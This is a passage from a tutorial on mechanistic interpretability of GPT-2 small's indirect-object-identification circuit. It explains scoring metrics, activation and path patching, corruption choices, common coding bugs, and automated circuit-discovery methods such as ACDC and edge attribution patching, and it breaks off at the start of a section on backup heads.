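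The logit difference is also a good metric because each head adds a vector to the residual stream, and so adds a roughly fixed amount to the difference, whatever the other heads do. A head's effect on the probability depends on the starting probability, so the same head can look important in one experiment and nearly useless in another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. If Mary and John were the only possible answers, a head that added 2 to the difference would raise the probability of " Mary" from 27% to 73% when the difference started at −1, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% when it started at 4.

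Rank, the place of " Mary" in the list of likely next tokens, is worse for exploration because it changes only in jumps. Suppose " Mary" is 3.5 logits behind " John" and restoring any one of four heads would add 1. " Mary" would still be behind after each restoration, so all four heads would seem to do nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda consider rank and accuracy better suited to a final check of a whole circuit, which tests whether the model gets the answer right.

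The loss on " Mary" falls when " Mary" becomes more likely relative to " John", but also when it becomes more likely relative to " the", so the loss doesn't isolate the choice between the two names. The loss also cannot go below zero. In the TransformerLens notebook's sentence about a bottle of milk, " Mary" already has a probability of 70%, which is a loss of 0.36, so no head can lower the loss by more than that.

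Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several scores, since each takes almost no extra compute once the model has run, and relying most on the logit difference when the scores conflict.

### A third token and a misleading average

The logit difference depends on only two of the 50,257 tokens. arena-in-12-weeks' *Finding circuits in language models* warns students that another token can have the highest logit without affecting the score. In the milk sentence, " the" has a logit of 15.38, slightly above " John" at 15.35. This is harmless because " Mary" has 18.09. If " the" had 20, the model would predict " the", and the difference between the names would still be 2.74. A student should therefore print the top few tokens for some prompts before starting.

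The average can also be high when the model fails on some prompts. Nine sentences at 4.5 and one at −5.5 average 3.5, even though the model gets the tenth badly wrong. The notebook's eight prompts average 3.55 but range from 1.72 to 5.77. On "When Dan and Sid went to the shops, Sid gave an apple to", the model prefers " Dan" by only 1.72. If Dan gives the apple instead, it prefers " Sid" by 5.28.

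In all four pairs of sentences, the model does better when the answer is the second name in the opening clause. Those four prompts average 4.55 and the other four average 2.56, a difference that the overall average of 3.55 does not show. Each name always appears in the same position in this small set, so the difference could also come from preferences for particular names.

### Three runs and a recovery score

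An activation patching experiment has three steps:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The student saves its internal values in a cache and records the score, say 3.5.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now " John", but the student still computes " Mary" minus " John" and gets −3.5.
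3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again. At one chosen place, such as the output of head 9.9, the student overwrites the value with the one from the clean cache. The later layers then run as usual. Suppose that the score is now 1.4.

The recovery score puts the patched result on a scale from the corrupted run to the clean one:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1.4 - (-3.5)}{3.5 - (-3.5)} = \frac{4.9}{7} = 0.7$$

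A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. In this example, the model has no preference between the names at 0.5. An average recovery of 0.5 can mean that every sentence ended in a tie, or that half of them flipped completely and the rest did not change. Recoveries of different heads need not add up to 1, so a recovery of 0.7 does not mean that a head contributes 70% of the total effect.

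Recovery values can fall below 0 or above 1, and this is not necessarily a bug. Suppose the name movers add 5 to the clean score and the negative name movers subtract 1.5, for a total of 3.5. In the corrupted run, where " John" is the right answer, the two contributions are −5 and 1.5. Patching in the clean output of only the name movers gives a score of 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 and a recovery of 10/7, or about 1.43. Patching only the negative name movers gives a score of −5 − 1.5 = −6.5 and a recovery of about −0.43. In the real model, patching a head can also change the outputs of heads in later layers, so the actual numbers would differ from this simple sum.

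Extreme values can also come from a small denominator. If the clean score is 0.2 and the corrupted score 0.1, a change of 0.05 in the patched run counts as a recovery of 0.5. arena-in-12-weeks warns that the ratio is unstable in such cases.

A patch can also raise the score by damaging the model. The corrupted run usually gives " John" a high logit, and a patch that disrupts the model and makes its predictions more even will lower that logit. The logit difference then rises even though the patch hasn't restored " Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

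### What the corrupted prompt removes

A patch can only reveal parts of the model that respond to whatever differs between the two prompts. Four common ways to corrupt the example sentence change different things:

| Corruption | Corrupted prompt | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the repeated name | When Mary and John …, Mary gave | which name occurs twice, and whether it came first or second | the opening clause; the fact that a name occurs twice |
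| Exchange the names throughout | When John and Mary …, Mary gave | which name occurs twice | whether the repeated name came first or second |
| Three unrelated names | When Alice and Bob …, Carol gave | every name; no name occurs twice | the template |
| Gaussian noise | the original words, with random numbers added to the embedding of S2 | the vector at S2, which no longer matches any token | all the other embeddings |

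Most exercises change one token, replacing the second occurrence of the repeated name with the other name. In the IOI circuit, this inverts both the token signal and the position signal, while exchanging the two names throughout the prompt inverts only the token signal.

As Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching*, an experiment with the swap does not show how the model recognises that the sentence needs a name, because it needs one in both runs. The swap is deliberately narrow so that the result is easier to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring and broad ones, such as replacing all the names, for checking a finished circuit.

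If the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names, it contains neither " Mary" nor " John", so the corrupted score should be near 0 instead of −3.5. A student therefore can't directly compare recovery scores from the two corruptions.

Adding Gaussian noise corrupts a prompt without requiring a matching second prompt. Researchers first used this method to locate facts in language models. The noise usually has three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. Heimersheim and Nanda cite evidence that with slightly less noise, the model can still give the right answer, in which case patching has nothing to restore.

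The bigger concern is that the model never received such vectors in training. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares noise at S2 with the swap on 500 IOI sentences. In clean runs, the name movers' attention to the indirect object averages 0.58. After the swap, the pattern is the same with the names reversed. After noise, their attention is split between the indirect object (0.26) and S1 (0.21), which doesn't happen on ordinary IOI sentences.

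Noise also made a patch's effect harder to measure. Restoring the clean values of the S-inhibition heads gave a recovery of 1.04 after the token swap but 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that other information damaged by the noise still reached the name movers. They call their evidence tentative, but recommend swapping tokens where possible and keeping noise for tasks with no suitable replacement token.

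### The average that still contained a repeated name

Ablation raises the same problem, because the replacement value also contains information. The researchers who mapped the IOI circuit overlooked this in early versions of their work, when they replaced a head's output with its average over IOI sentences built from the same template. Ablating the duplicate token and induction heads this way had little effect, even though these heads detect the repeated name.

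The averages over IOI sentences had removed the information about which name was repeated, but not the information that a name was repeated. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a duplicate token head writes 1 in some direction whenever a name occurs twice, and 0 otherwise. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so the head's average over IOI sentences is also 1. Replacing its output with 1 changes nothing, and the head appears useless. In the finished paper, Wang and colleagues average over ABC prompts, which repeat no name, so the average is 0 and using it removes the signal.

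The position signal can survive in the same way. If all the averaged sentences put the repeated name second, their average also contains a pointer to the second name.

A student can catch the mistake before ablating anything by listing what all the sentences in the reference set have in common, because the ablation will leave those features in place. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) uses values from another input instead of averages. The student has to choose that input just as carefully, since another IOI sentence also repeats a name.

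### Noising and denoising

The three runs above are an example of denoising, which puts a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the behaviour depends on the clean value it replaces.

The two can give different results for the same head. For example, a component C may depend on two earlier components, A and B. C may work only when both have their clean values (the AND case) or whenever at least one does (the OR case).

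| | Denoise A only | Noise A only |
|---|---|---|
| C needs A AND B | nothing changes, because B is still corrupted | C fails |
| C needs A OR B | C recovers | nothing changes, because B is still clean |

Denoising one component at a time therefore misses A and B in the AND case, and noising one at a time misses them in the OR case. This example comes from Heimersheim and Nanda, whose description of the OR case is contradictory because they twice write "denoising" where they mean "noising".

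An experiment by Zhang and Nanda seems to show a real AND case. They replaced the two names in the opening clause with random ones but kept S2, giving prompts such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to". Denoising then identified the name movers and negative name movers but none of the S-inhibition heads. A likely reason is that the correct answer requires both a pointer to the right place and the name " Mary" at that place. Restoring an S-inhibition head brings back only the pointer, so the name movers copy " Alice". A name mover's clean output already contains " Mary", so restoring that output is enough. Backup heads, which take over when others fail, are closer to the OR case.

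A successful denoising patch shows that restoring the clean value at one place can recover the answer, given everything the two prompts share. The patched component may not have computed the answer alone, because a value in a late layer already includes the results of earlier layers, and restoring it makes restoring them unnecessary. A successful noising patch shows that the model's answer depends on the value when the rest of the run is clean. A failed noising patch is weaker evidence that the answer does not depend on the value, because another component may have compensated.

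Nanda considers evidence that a component is sufficient much stronger than evidence that it merely matters, though he thinks both are useful. On the TransformerLens notebook's prompts, the choice between noising and denoising makes no difference to the averages. Each sentence serves once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one, so noising one sentence is the same run as denoising its partner, with the sign of the score reversed. If denoising a head gives an average recovery of 0.7, noising it must leave exactly 0.3. To distinguish AND cases from OR cases, a student needs a corruption that removes the behaviour, such as three unrelated names.

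### What the heatmaps should look like

In the usual exercise, students patch the residual stream at the start of each layer, one token position at a time, and show the recoveries in a grid with layers as rows and positions as columns. The notebook's prompts have 15 tokens, including the start-of-text token, so this takes 12 × 15 = 180 patched runs.

With the repeated name swapped, the grid has two bright columns. The S2 column is close to 1 in the early layers and fades around layers 7 and 8, while the END column starts close to 0 and brightens as S2 fades. This matches the circuit, in which the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 move information from S2 to END.

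Some values in the grid are known in advance and only test the code. The two prompts are identical before S2, so the columns for those positions must be exactly 0. At the start of layer 0, only S2 differs, so patching it must give exactly 1. The information must also reach END eventually, because the model makes its prediction there. Nanda finds it more interesting that the information moves from S2 to END fairly suddenly, without stopping at words in between such as " gave" or " bag".

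The bright cells show where the information about S2 is, but not what the model does with it. Nanda describes a different circuit that would produce the same picture. A head in layer 7 or 8 could copy the name " John" itself to END, and later heads could then copy every earlier name except that one. The model would then detect the duplicate at END instead of S2. A long column of bright cells also does not mean every layer contributes, since the residual stream carries the same information upward until something changes it.

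The TransformerLens notebook next patches the outputs of attention layers and MLPs separately. The early attention layers that matter act at S2 and the later ones at END, with strong effects in layers 7, 8 and 9. Among the MLPs, only the first matters much. The notebook then patches each head's output, which gives 144 results, one per head. The heads that matter are 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 in the early layers; 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 in the middle; and 9.9 late. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 have negative effects. The notebook later lists one of the induction heads as L5H0, a typo for 5.5.

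A student can also patch only a head's attention pattern or only its value vectors. Nearly all of the effect comes from the pattern in the early and late heads, and from the values in the middle heads. The late heads attend to names in the opening clause, which the swap leaves unchanged, so the values there are the same in both runs and only the attention can differ. The middle heads attend to S2 in both runs, but the swap changes the information there.

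Large sweeps become slow, because each patch needs its own run. Testing every head at every position on these prompts takes 2,160 runs. Attribution patching estimates all of them from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients. For an internal value $a$, the estimated change in the score is

$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. This treats the model as if the score changed in a straight line between the two values. Nanda found the estimate decent for small pieces such as the output of one head and poor for the whole residual stream, and he recommends it for finding candidates that a student then patches properly.

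### Heads that direct logit attribution misses

Courses often teach direct logit attribution before patching, because it needs only one run and no corrupted prompt. It measures how far a head's output at END points toward one name and away from the other:

$$\frac{h_{\text{END}}}{\sigma} \cdot \left( W_U[\text{IO}] - W_U[\text{S}] \right)$$

Here $W_U[\text{IO}]$ and $W_U[\text{S}]$ are the unembedding vectors of the two names, and $\sigma$ is the scale used by the final layer normalisation in that run. Since the residual stream is a sum, the contributions of all heads, MLPs and starting vectors add up to the logit difference, apart from constant bias terms. On the notebook's eight prompts the biases cancel, and the sum is 3.552, the same as the measured average.

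The same calculation on the running total shows when the answer appears. The result stays near 0 until layer 7. Almost all of the gain comes from the attention heads in layer 9, and attention layers 10 and 11 then reduce the result. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 make the largest positive contributions, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 make the largest negative ones. Head 10.7 alone multiplies the odds of the wrong name over the right one by about seven.

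This calculation includes only what components write at END, so it misses what heads 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 write at S2. The S-inhibition heads do write at END, but they barely appear because their output changes where the name movers attend and need not point toward either name. A student who stopped here would wrongly conclude that the model does the task in its last three layers. Patching finds both groups of heads because the rest of the model runs with the patched value, so the score includes effects that pass through later heads.

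For the same reason, patching alone cannot distinguish a head that writes the answer from one whose output a later head uses to write it. Comparing patching with direct attribution partly separates the two cases, because a head with a large patching effect and almost no direct attribution, such as 8.6, must act mainly through later components. Identifying those components requires patching one path between two heads at a time.

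### Different settings find different heads

Zhang and Nanda measured how much these choices affect the list of heads that a student would report. They denoised each head in turn and counted it as found if its recovery was more than two standard deviations from the average head's. A selection of their results on IOI shows the differences:

| Corruption | Score | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
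|---|---|---|---|
| Swap S2 | logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Swap S2 | probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Noise on S2 | logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise on S2 | probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Random names for IO and S1 | logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Random names for IO and S1 | probability | 9.9 | none |

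Every head in the table belongs to the published circuit, but head 0.10 appears with the wrong sign. This head normally helps detect the repeated name. Its attention from S2 to S1 largely disappears under noise, probably because a head in layer 0 reads the noisy embedding directly.

Probability misses negative heads because the original answer's probability is already low in the corrupted run. After the swap it is only 0.03, so a patch can't lower it by more than that, and the threshold for counting a head was a fall of 0.027. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, so it wasn't counted. With three unrelated names, the starting probability is 0.0005, and the probability metric detects neither negative head, though the logit difference still detects both.

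The choice of corrupted token has an even larger effect. The swap reveals heads that carry information about the repeated name, but only one of the three name movers. Using random names in the opening clause reveals all three name movers but misses the heads that direct their attention. Together, the logit difference rows include only ten of the circuit's 26 heads, so Zhang and Nanda consider it necessary to patch paths between heads to find the rest.

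arena-in-12-weeks' *The IOI circuit & activation patching*, an earlier version of the course page, tells students that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 should all be strongly positive in the head-by-head map. But when Zhang and Nanda swapped the repeated name, only 9.9 of the three passed their threshold, so a student whose map is faint at 9.6 and 10.0 has probably not made a mistake.

The two methods also give different results on tasks other than IOI. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as swapping the subject did. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, swapping the numbers gave a sharper peak than noise did. Since neither method consistently exaggerates the effect, a student can't correct for the choice afterwards and should report the corruption and the score along with the heads.

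### Bugs that still produce a plausible plot

According to arena-in-12-weeks, most bugs in this exercise are swapped variables. Its remedy is a strict set of names: `clean_tokens`, `corrupted_tokens`, `clean_cache`, `corrupted_cache` and `patched_logits`. The recovery formula predicts what each mix-up should look like:

| Mistake | What the student sees |
|---|---|
| Corrupted values patched into the corrupted run | 0 everywhere |
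| Clean values patched into the clean run | 1 everywhere |
| Corrupted values patched into the clean run | 1 almost everywhere, and low values where the bright cells should be |
| Each run scored with its own prompt's right answer | both baselines near 3.5, so the formula divides by almost 0 |

The last mistake is easy to make because the right answer changes from " Mary" to " John" in the corrupted prompt. Both runs must still use " Mary" minus " John". The clean and corrupted averages on the notebook's prompts should be 3.55 and −3.55, and both are worth printing before patching anything.

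Names that take several tokens cause two problems. First, the whole name has no single logit, and comparing the logits of first tokens may mean comparing fragments that many names share. Second, a longer name shifts every later word to the right. If one prompt has S2 at position 10 and another has a comma there, patching position 10 replaces different things in the two prompts. Students should run every name through the TransformerLens function `to_single_token`, which looks up a name as one token.

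Prompts of different lengths cause a similar problem at the end of the sentence. A batch needs rows of equal length, so the software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. If the padding goes on the right, the last position in a short row is padding, and the logits there give a meaningless prediction. According to a code comment in arena-in-12-weeks, TransformerLens pads on the left. The TransformerLens notebook, however, tells users to set `model.tokenizer.padding_side = 'left'` themselves, so setting it explicitly is safer than relying on the default.

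Left padding lines up END across prompts but may not line up S2, since the number of words between them can vary. Both positions line up if the prompts have the same number of tokens and the names in the same places. The notebook's heatmaps average over all eight prompts but take their axis labels from the first, so the plot won't show whether another prompt has its words in different places.

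## Path patching by hand

Head 8.6 must affect the answer through later components, but activation patching doesn't identify them. Path patching tests one candidate at a time to see whether head 8.6 affects the answer through it. The experimenter changes only what the candidate (the receiver) gets from head 8.6 (the sender), and leaves the sender's output unchanged for every other component.

### Three routes through a toy network

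A toy network shows why patching whole components can't answer this question. A sender $s$ is 2 on the original input and 0 on the new one. It feeds a middle part $h$, a receiver $r$ and the output:

$$h = s, \qquad r = 3s + h, \qquad \text{output} = r + s$$

On the original input, $h$ is 2, $r$ is 8 and the output is 10. On the new input, all three are 0. Patching $s$ everywhere lowers the output by 10, and patching $r$ lowers it by 8.

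A different network gives the same two results. Let $u$ be another input that also goes from 2 to 0, and let $r = 4u$ and output $= r + 5s$. Patching $s$ still lowers the output by 10 and patching $r$ still lowers it by 8, but here $r$ does not depend on $s$.

To tell the two networks apart, give $s$ its new value on one route at a time. In the first network this gives:

| Route that gets the new value | $r$ | Output | Cost |
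|---|---|---|---|
| $s \to r$ | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 6 |
| $s \to$ output | 8 | 8 + 0 = 8 | 2 |
| $s \to h \to r$ | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 2 |

In the second network, the route from $s$ to $r$ costs 0.

The three reductions add up to 10 only because the first network is linear. Suppose $r$ can't go above 6, so $r = \min(3s + h,\ 6)$. The original output is now 8, and patching $s$ everywhere lowers it by 8. Patching the routes one at a time lowers it by 4, 2 and 0, which add up to only 6. The route through $h$ seems to do nothing because $3s$ alone is enough to keep $r$ at 6. The sum can also be too large. With $r = \max(3s + h - 4,\ 0)$, patching $s$ everywhere lowers the output by 6, but patching the routes one at a time lowers it by 4, 2 and 2, which add up to 8.

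GPT-2 is nonlinear too, so a student shouldn't present the effects of several paths as shares of a total.

### The algorithm

Wang and colleagues need four forward passes to measure the effect of one path. Their original input is an IOI sentence, and the new input is the matching ABC prompt.

```
Run 1: run x_new,  save every head's output in new_cache
Run 2: run x_orig, save every head's output in orig_cache

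Run 3: run x_orig again
       for each head:
           if head == sender: output = new_cache[head]
           else:              output = orig_cache[head]
       recompute every MLP and layer norm
       save the receiver's query (or key, or value)

Run 4: run x_orig again, with no head frozen
       replace only the receiver's query with the saved one

effect = logit_diff(run 4) - logit_diff(run 2)
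```

Freezing a head means holding it at its original output. In run 3 the receiver's output is frozen too, but the model computes the receiver's query before that output, so the student can still save the query.

For the route $s \to r$ in the first toy network, run 3 sets $s$ to 0 and holds $h$ at 2, so $r$ is 2. Run 4 returns $s$ to 2 but uses the value of $r$ saved from run 3. The output is 4, which is 6 lower than in the original run.

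Freezing the other heads removes every route that passes through one of them. Wang and colleagues leave the MLPs unfrozen because they trace connections between attention heads and count a route through an MLP as direct. Their search never considers an MLP as a sender, so if they froze the MLPs, it would miss any influence that reaches a receiver through one. In the toy, if $h$ were an MLP, run 3 would update it and the effect of $s \to r$ would be 8. Freezing $h$ would give 6, which includes only the effect of what $r$ reads straight from $s$.

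If a student froze the MLPs and the scale of the final layer normalisation, a head's measured effect on the logits would be only the change in its direct logit attribution, which the student can compute without running the model again. Recomputing the MLPs adds their response to the head's changed output to the measured effect.

### From heads to logits

ARENA's exercise applies the algorithm twice, in the order in which Wang and colleagues found the circuit. The first receiver is the final residual stream at END. Only the last layer normalisation and the unembedding come after it, so the logits from run 3 can be used directly and run 4 is unnecessary. Testing all 144 heads takes 146 runs of the batch. A convenient score is the change in the average logit difference divided by its original value of about 3.5, so a score of −1 means the two names have equal logits on average.

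The map should show large drops for the name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and large increases for the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10. Nearly all other heads should be close to 0, including 5.5 and 8.6, which stand out under activation patching. Those two heads affect the answer through the name movers, so freezing the name movers blocks their effect. Heads 9.6 and 10.0 should be easier to see here than in a map made by swapping the repeated name, because an ABC prompt replaces the names they copy.

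### From heads to the name movers' queries

The second set of receivers is the queries of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 at END. Run 3 can save all three at once, because the frozen heads keep one name mover from affecting another. Run 4 then replaces all three.

The S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) should show a clear drop. A head in layer 9 can reach only the query of 10.0, and heads in layers 10 and 11 can't reach any of the three queries. That leaves the 120 heads in layers 0 to 9 as possible senders. Each needs two runs, for a total of 242 including the two that fill the caches.

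In run 4 the new queries change where the name movers attend, which affects every later component. The experiment therefore fixes the route from the sender to the receiver but not from the receiver to the output. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) raises this objection to existing path patching methods, which change a group of paths that share certain edges rather than a single path. It proposes a method that patches one complete path from the input embeddings to the logits, and reports that this recovers the published IOI circuit.

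### Mistakes and how to catch them

Most mistakes in this exercise still produce a map with no error message. Each has a typical symptom:

| Mistake | What the student sees | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Other heads left unfrozen in run 3 | 8.6 and other S-inhibition heads appear in the logits map | every head except the sender matches the original cache in run 3 |
| Sender frozen with the rest | 0 for every head | the sender's output in run 3 matches the new cache |
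| Caches exchanged | a large drop for almost every head | a layer 11 sender leaves the query of 9.9 unchanged |
| Whole residual stream replaced in run 4 instead of the query | 9.6 and 9.9 appear as senders in the query map | the keys and values of 9.9 match the original run |
| Wrong position | 0 for every head, or a faint map | print the token at the chosen index in every prompt |
| Hooks left on from an earlier run | results depend on the order in which cells run | after the sweep, an unpatched run gives the same logit difference as before |

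Two of these mistakes add routes that the student meant to exclude. In the toy network, both give 8 for $s \to r$ instead of 6. Leaving the other heads unfrozen adds the route through $h$. Replacing the whole residual stream adds the route from $s$ to the output, because later components read the same stream. In GPT-2, if the student replaces the stream entering layer 10 to change the query of 10.0, the result also includes the direct effect of 9.9 on the logits.

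If a student swaps the two caches, every head except the sender gets its value from the ABC prompt. The model then has no information about which name is repeated, so the preference disappears no matter which sender the student picks.

Using the wrong position gives exact zeros because only the sender can carry new information between positions in run 3. Every other head is frozen, and MLPs work on each position separately. If the student changes the sender's output at END but saves a value at S2, that value cannot have changed. This mistake is easy to make when adapting the query exercise to the next step of the circuit, where the senders write at S2 and the receivers are the S-inhibition heads' values at S2. The index of S2 also differs between templates, so the student has to look it up for each prompt.

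A hook is a function that the software runs at a chosen point in the forward pass to read or overwrite a value. If the hooks that freeze the heads stay on in run 4, the name movers' outputs can't change with the new queries, and the whole map is 0. If the hook that changes the sender stays on, the result also includes that change's other effects. In TransformerLens, `model.reset_hooks()` removes the hooks.

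The easiest test is to include senders in the same layer as the receiver or a later one. Their effect must be 0 apart from rounding error, because a head's output can't reach other heads in its own layer or earlier layers. A larger effect for 10.7 → 9.9 means the code is wrong. This test detects both swapped caches and a sender hook left on in run 4.

Of these mistakes, arena-in-12-weeks covers only the exchanged caches, in its warning about swapped variables. The others can be deduced from the algorithm. In the current version of the course, students are told to stop before ARENA's path patching section, which is optional, so there may be few published accounts of where beginners go wrong.

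### Testing a whole explanation

Path patching can also test a complete explanation. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) write an explanation as a set of paths from input to output that should matter. They feed a different input into all the other paths and check that the output stays the same. This reverses the search for IOI heads, where one patches a path that may matter and looks for a large change in the output.

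Paths often share components, so the researchers copy each shared component until every path has its own copy of the input. The first toy network becomes

$$\text{output} = 3s_1 + s_2 + s_3$$

where $s_1$ enters by the route $s \to r$, $s_2$ by the route through $h$, and $s_3$ goes straight to the output. To test the claim that only $s \to r$ matters, leave $s_1$ at 2 and set the other two to 0. The output is 6 instead of 10, an unexplained effect of 4. Changing all three inputs would have an effect of 10, so

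$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{unexplained effect}}{\text{total effect}} = 1 - \frac{4}{10} = 60\%$$

For a real model, both effects are averages over many pairs of inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues usually take the absolute difference for each pair before averaging, which prevents a rise on some inputs from cancelling a fall on others. The average logit difference in the IOI exercise allows this cancellation.

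They applied this to the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model with one previous token head (0.0) and two induction heads (1.5 and 1.6). They split the account into three claims: an induction head's value depends only on the token it attends to, its query depends only on the current token, and its key depends only on what the previous token head wrote. Tested separately on ordinary web text, the claims explained 64.1%, 48.7% and about 53% of the heads' effect on the loss, but together they explained only 28.2%. A score of 0% corresponds to treating every path through the two induction heads as unimportant.

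The researchers then added paths to the explanation in stages:

| Paths included | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The standard account | 28.2% |
| Also other layer 0 heads that pass on the relevant token | 48.6% |
| Also earlier tokens, for matches of up to three tokens | 55.2% |
| Also paths that let head 1.5 favour tokens likely to repeat | 73.5% |

The last addition came from looking at individual tokens where the patched model did worse. Head 1.5 seems to copy some earlier tokens because words like them tend to recur, whether or not the current token matches anything. The standard account therefore describes something these heads do, but leaves out most of their effect on ordinary text.

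A high score shows that the chosen paths are enough to reproduce the behaviour on the tested data, but not that they are the only ones that matter. For example, if a model's output depends on what the majority of five identical heads compute, an explanation that includes any three of them scores 100%, although the model uses all five.

The researchers found these refinements mostly by inspecting attention patterns, which takes time. They also tried a simple automatic method that ranks the heads by the effect of patching each one, then adds them to the explanation in that order. They used prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", with different numbers, which GPT-2 small tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. Keeping only the paths through heads 9.1 and 8.8 recovered 72.8% of the effect, and eight heads recovered 98.0%.

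### Searching every edge

An edge is a direct connection from one component's output to an input of a later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value count as separate inputs. A student can test every head with exact patching in a few hundred runs, but searching all edges, or the heads of a much larger model, takes far longer.

ACDC, or Automatic Circuit Discovery, automates the exact search. It starts at the output, works backwards, and needs a separate forward pass for every edge (*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, 2024). According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of search, ACDC removes an edge whenever the task score stays within a set tolerance of the full model's. The remaining edges form the circuit. ACDC tests each edge with a real intervention, but it never restores an edge it has removed, so the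 order of testing can affect the result.

Attribution patching, the gradient estimate used for large sweeps over heads, avoids these separate runs. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies it to edges, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). An edge's score is the absolute value of the usual estimate, calculated for the value the edge carries, with the gradient taken in the clean run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are still enough to score every edge. The student then keeps the $k$ edges with the highest scores.

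Syed and colleagues tested how well this ranking recovers circuits that people had found by hand, using IOI and two other tasks. EAP did best on two of the three, and ACDC with KL divergence, a measure of how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones, did best on the third. On IOI, only six edges outside the published circuit had an absolute score above 0.25. Syed and colleagues say the number of passes ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of components. At one pass per edge, it grows only with roughly the square of that number, which is still a lot of computation.

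EAP ranks edges well even though its estimates of their effects are inaccurate. The researchers compared its scores with exact patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. The scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), which were on average about half as large as EAP estimated. Running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges gave better results than EAP alone, and the researchers recommend that order.

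EAP also fails completely when the metric is KL divergence from the unpatched model. Before any patching, this divergence is 0, its minimum, so the gradient is 0 and every edge scores 0. Using the logit difference as the metric avoids this problem.

Gradients can vanish for other reasons. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that when the score is locally flat at the clean input, a gradient taken there underestimates edges that matter. EAP-IG, a variant that uses integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the corrupted and the clean input. The toy network with $r$ capped at 6 shows the difference:

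| Edge | Exact cost | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s \to r$ | 4 | 0 | 4.5 |
| $h \to r$ | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| $s \to$ output | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 6 | 2 | 8 |

On the original input, $3s + h$ is 8, which is above the cap, so a small change in $s$ or $h$ has no effect on $r$ and EAP gives both edges a score of 0. As $s$ goes from 0 to 2, $r$ is below the cap for three quarters of the way, so EAP-IG multiplies the uncapped effects of 6 and 2 by 0.75. The EAP-IG scores add up to 8, the true effect of patching $s$ everywhere, but the individual scores differ from the effects of patching each edge alone.

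EAP-IG takes more compute because each point on the line needs its own gradient. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the version interpolating between inputs has the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods. Relevance patching needs only one backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes how it keeps the same product but replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from layer to layer.

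*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) estimates the likely error of attribution patching by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for the curvature of the score. Suppose the score is $m = a^2$ and we patch $a$ from 2 to 0. The true change is −4. The gradient at 2 is 4, so attribution patching estimates 4 × (−2) = −8. The curvature term is ½ × 2 × (−2)² = 4, and adding it gives the exact answer, −4. The size of the curvature term divided by the size of the first estimate, here 4/8 = 0.5, indicates how far to trust that estimate. The estimate is probably reliable when this ratio is near 0, but the error may be as large as the estimate itself when the ratio is near 1.

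Zhang and Wang find that most of the error comes from nonlinear parts of the network after the patched component. Correcting only for the nonlinearity at the component itself gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Their own correction takes about three times as much compute as one backward pass, so they suggest scoring every component with plain attribution patching and correcting the scores only for components with a high warning value. For large patches, they split the change into several steps and correct each one. In the hardest setting they tested, this was more accurate than integrated gradients and used less than a third of the compute.

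All of these methods produce a list of components or edges but don't show what any of them does. A student who finds head 9.9 this way still needs its attention pattern and copy score to learn that it copies names.

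## Backup heads and self-repair

GPT-2 small keeps most of its preference for " Mary" even when all three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) are ablated at once. When Wang and colleagues did this, the logit difference fell by only about 5%, or roughly 0.2 out of 3.56, because other components made up for nearly all of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

### The eight backup heads

To find the components responsible, Wang and colleagues ablated the three name movers and repeated their path patching to the logits. They chose eight heads that belonged to no other class and now changed the logit difference by more than 2%, and named them backup name movers. They call the choice of eight arbitrary and report that the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit.

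The eight heads behave quite differently from one another in the intact model:

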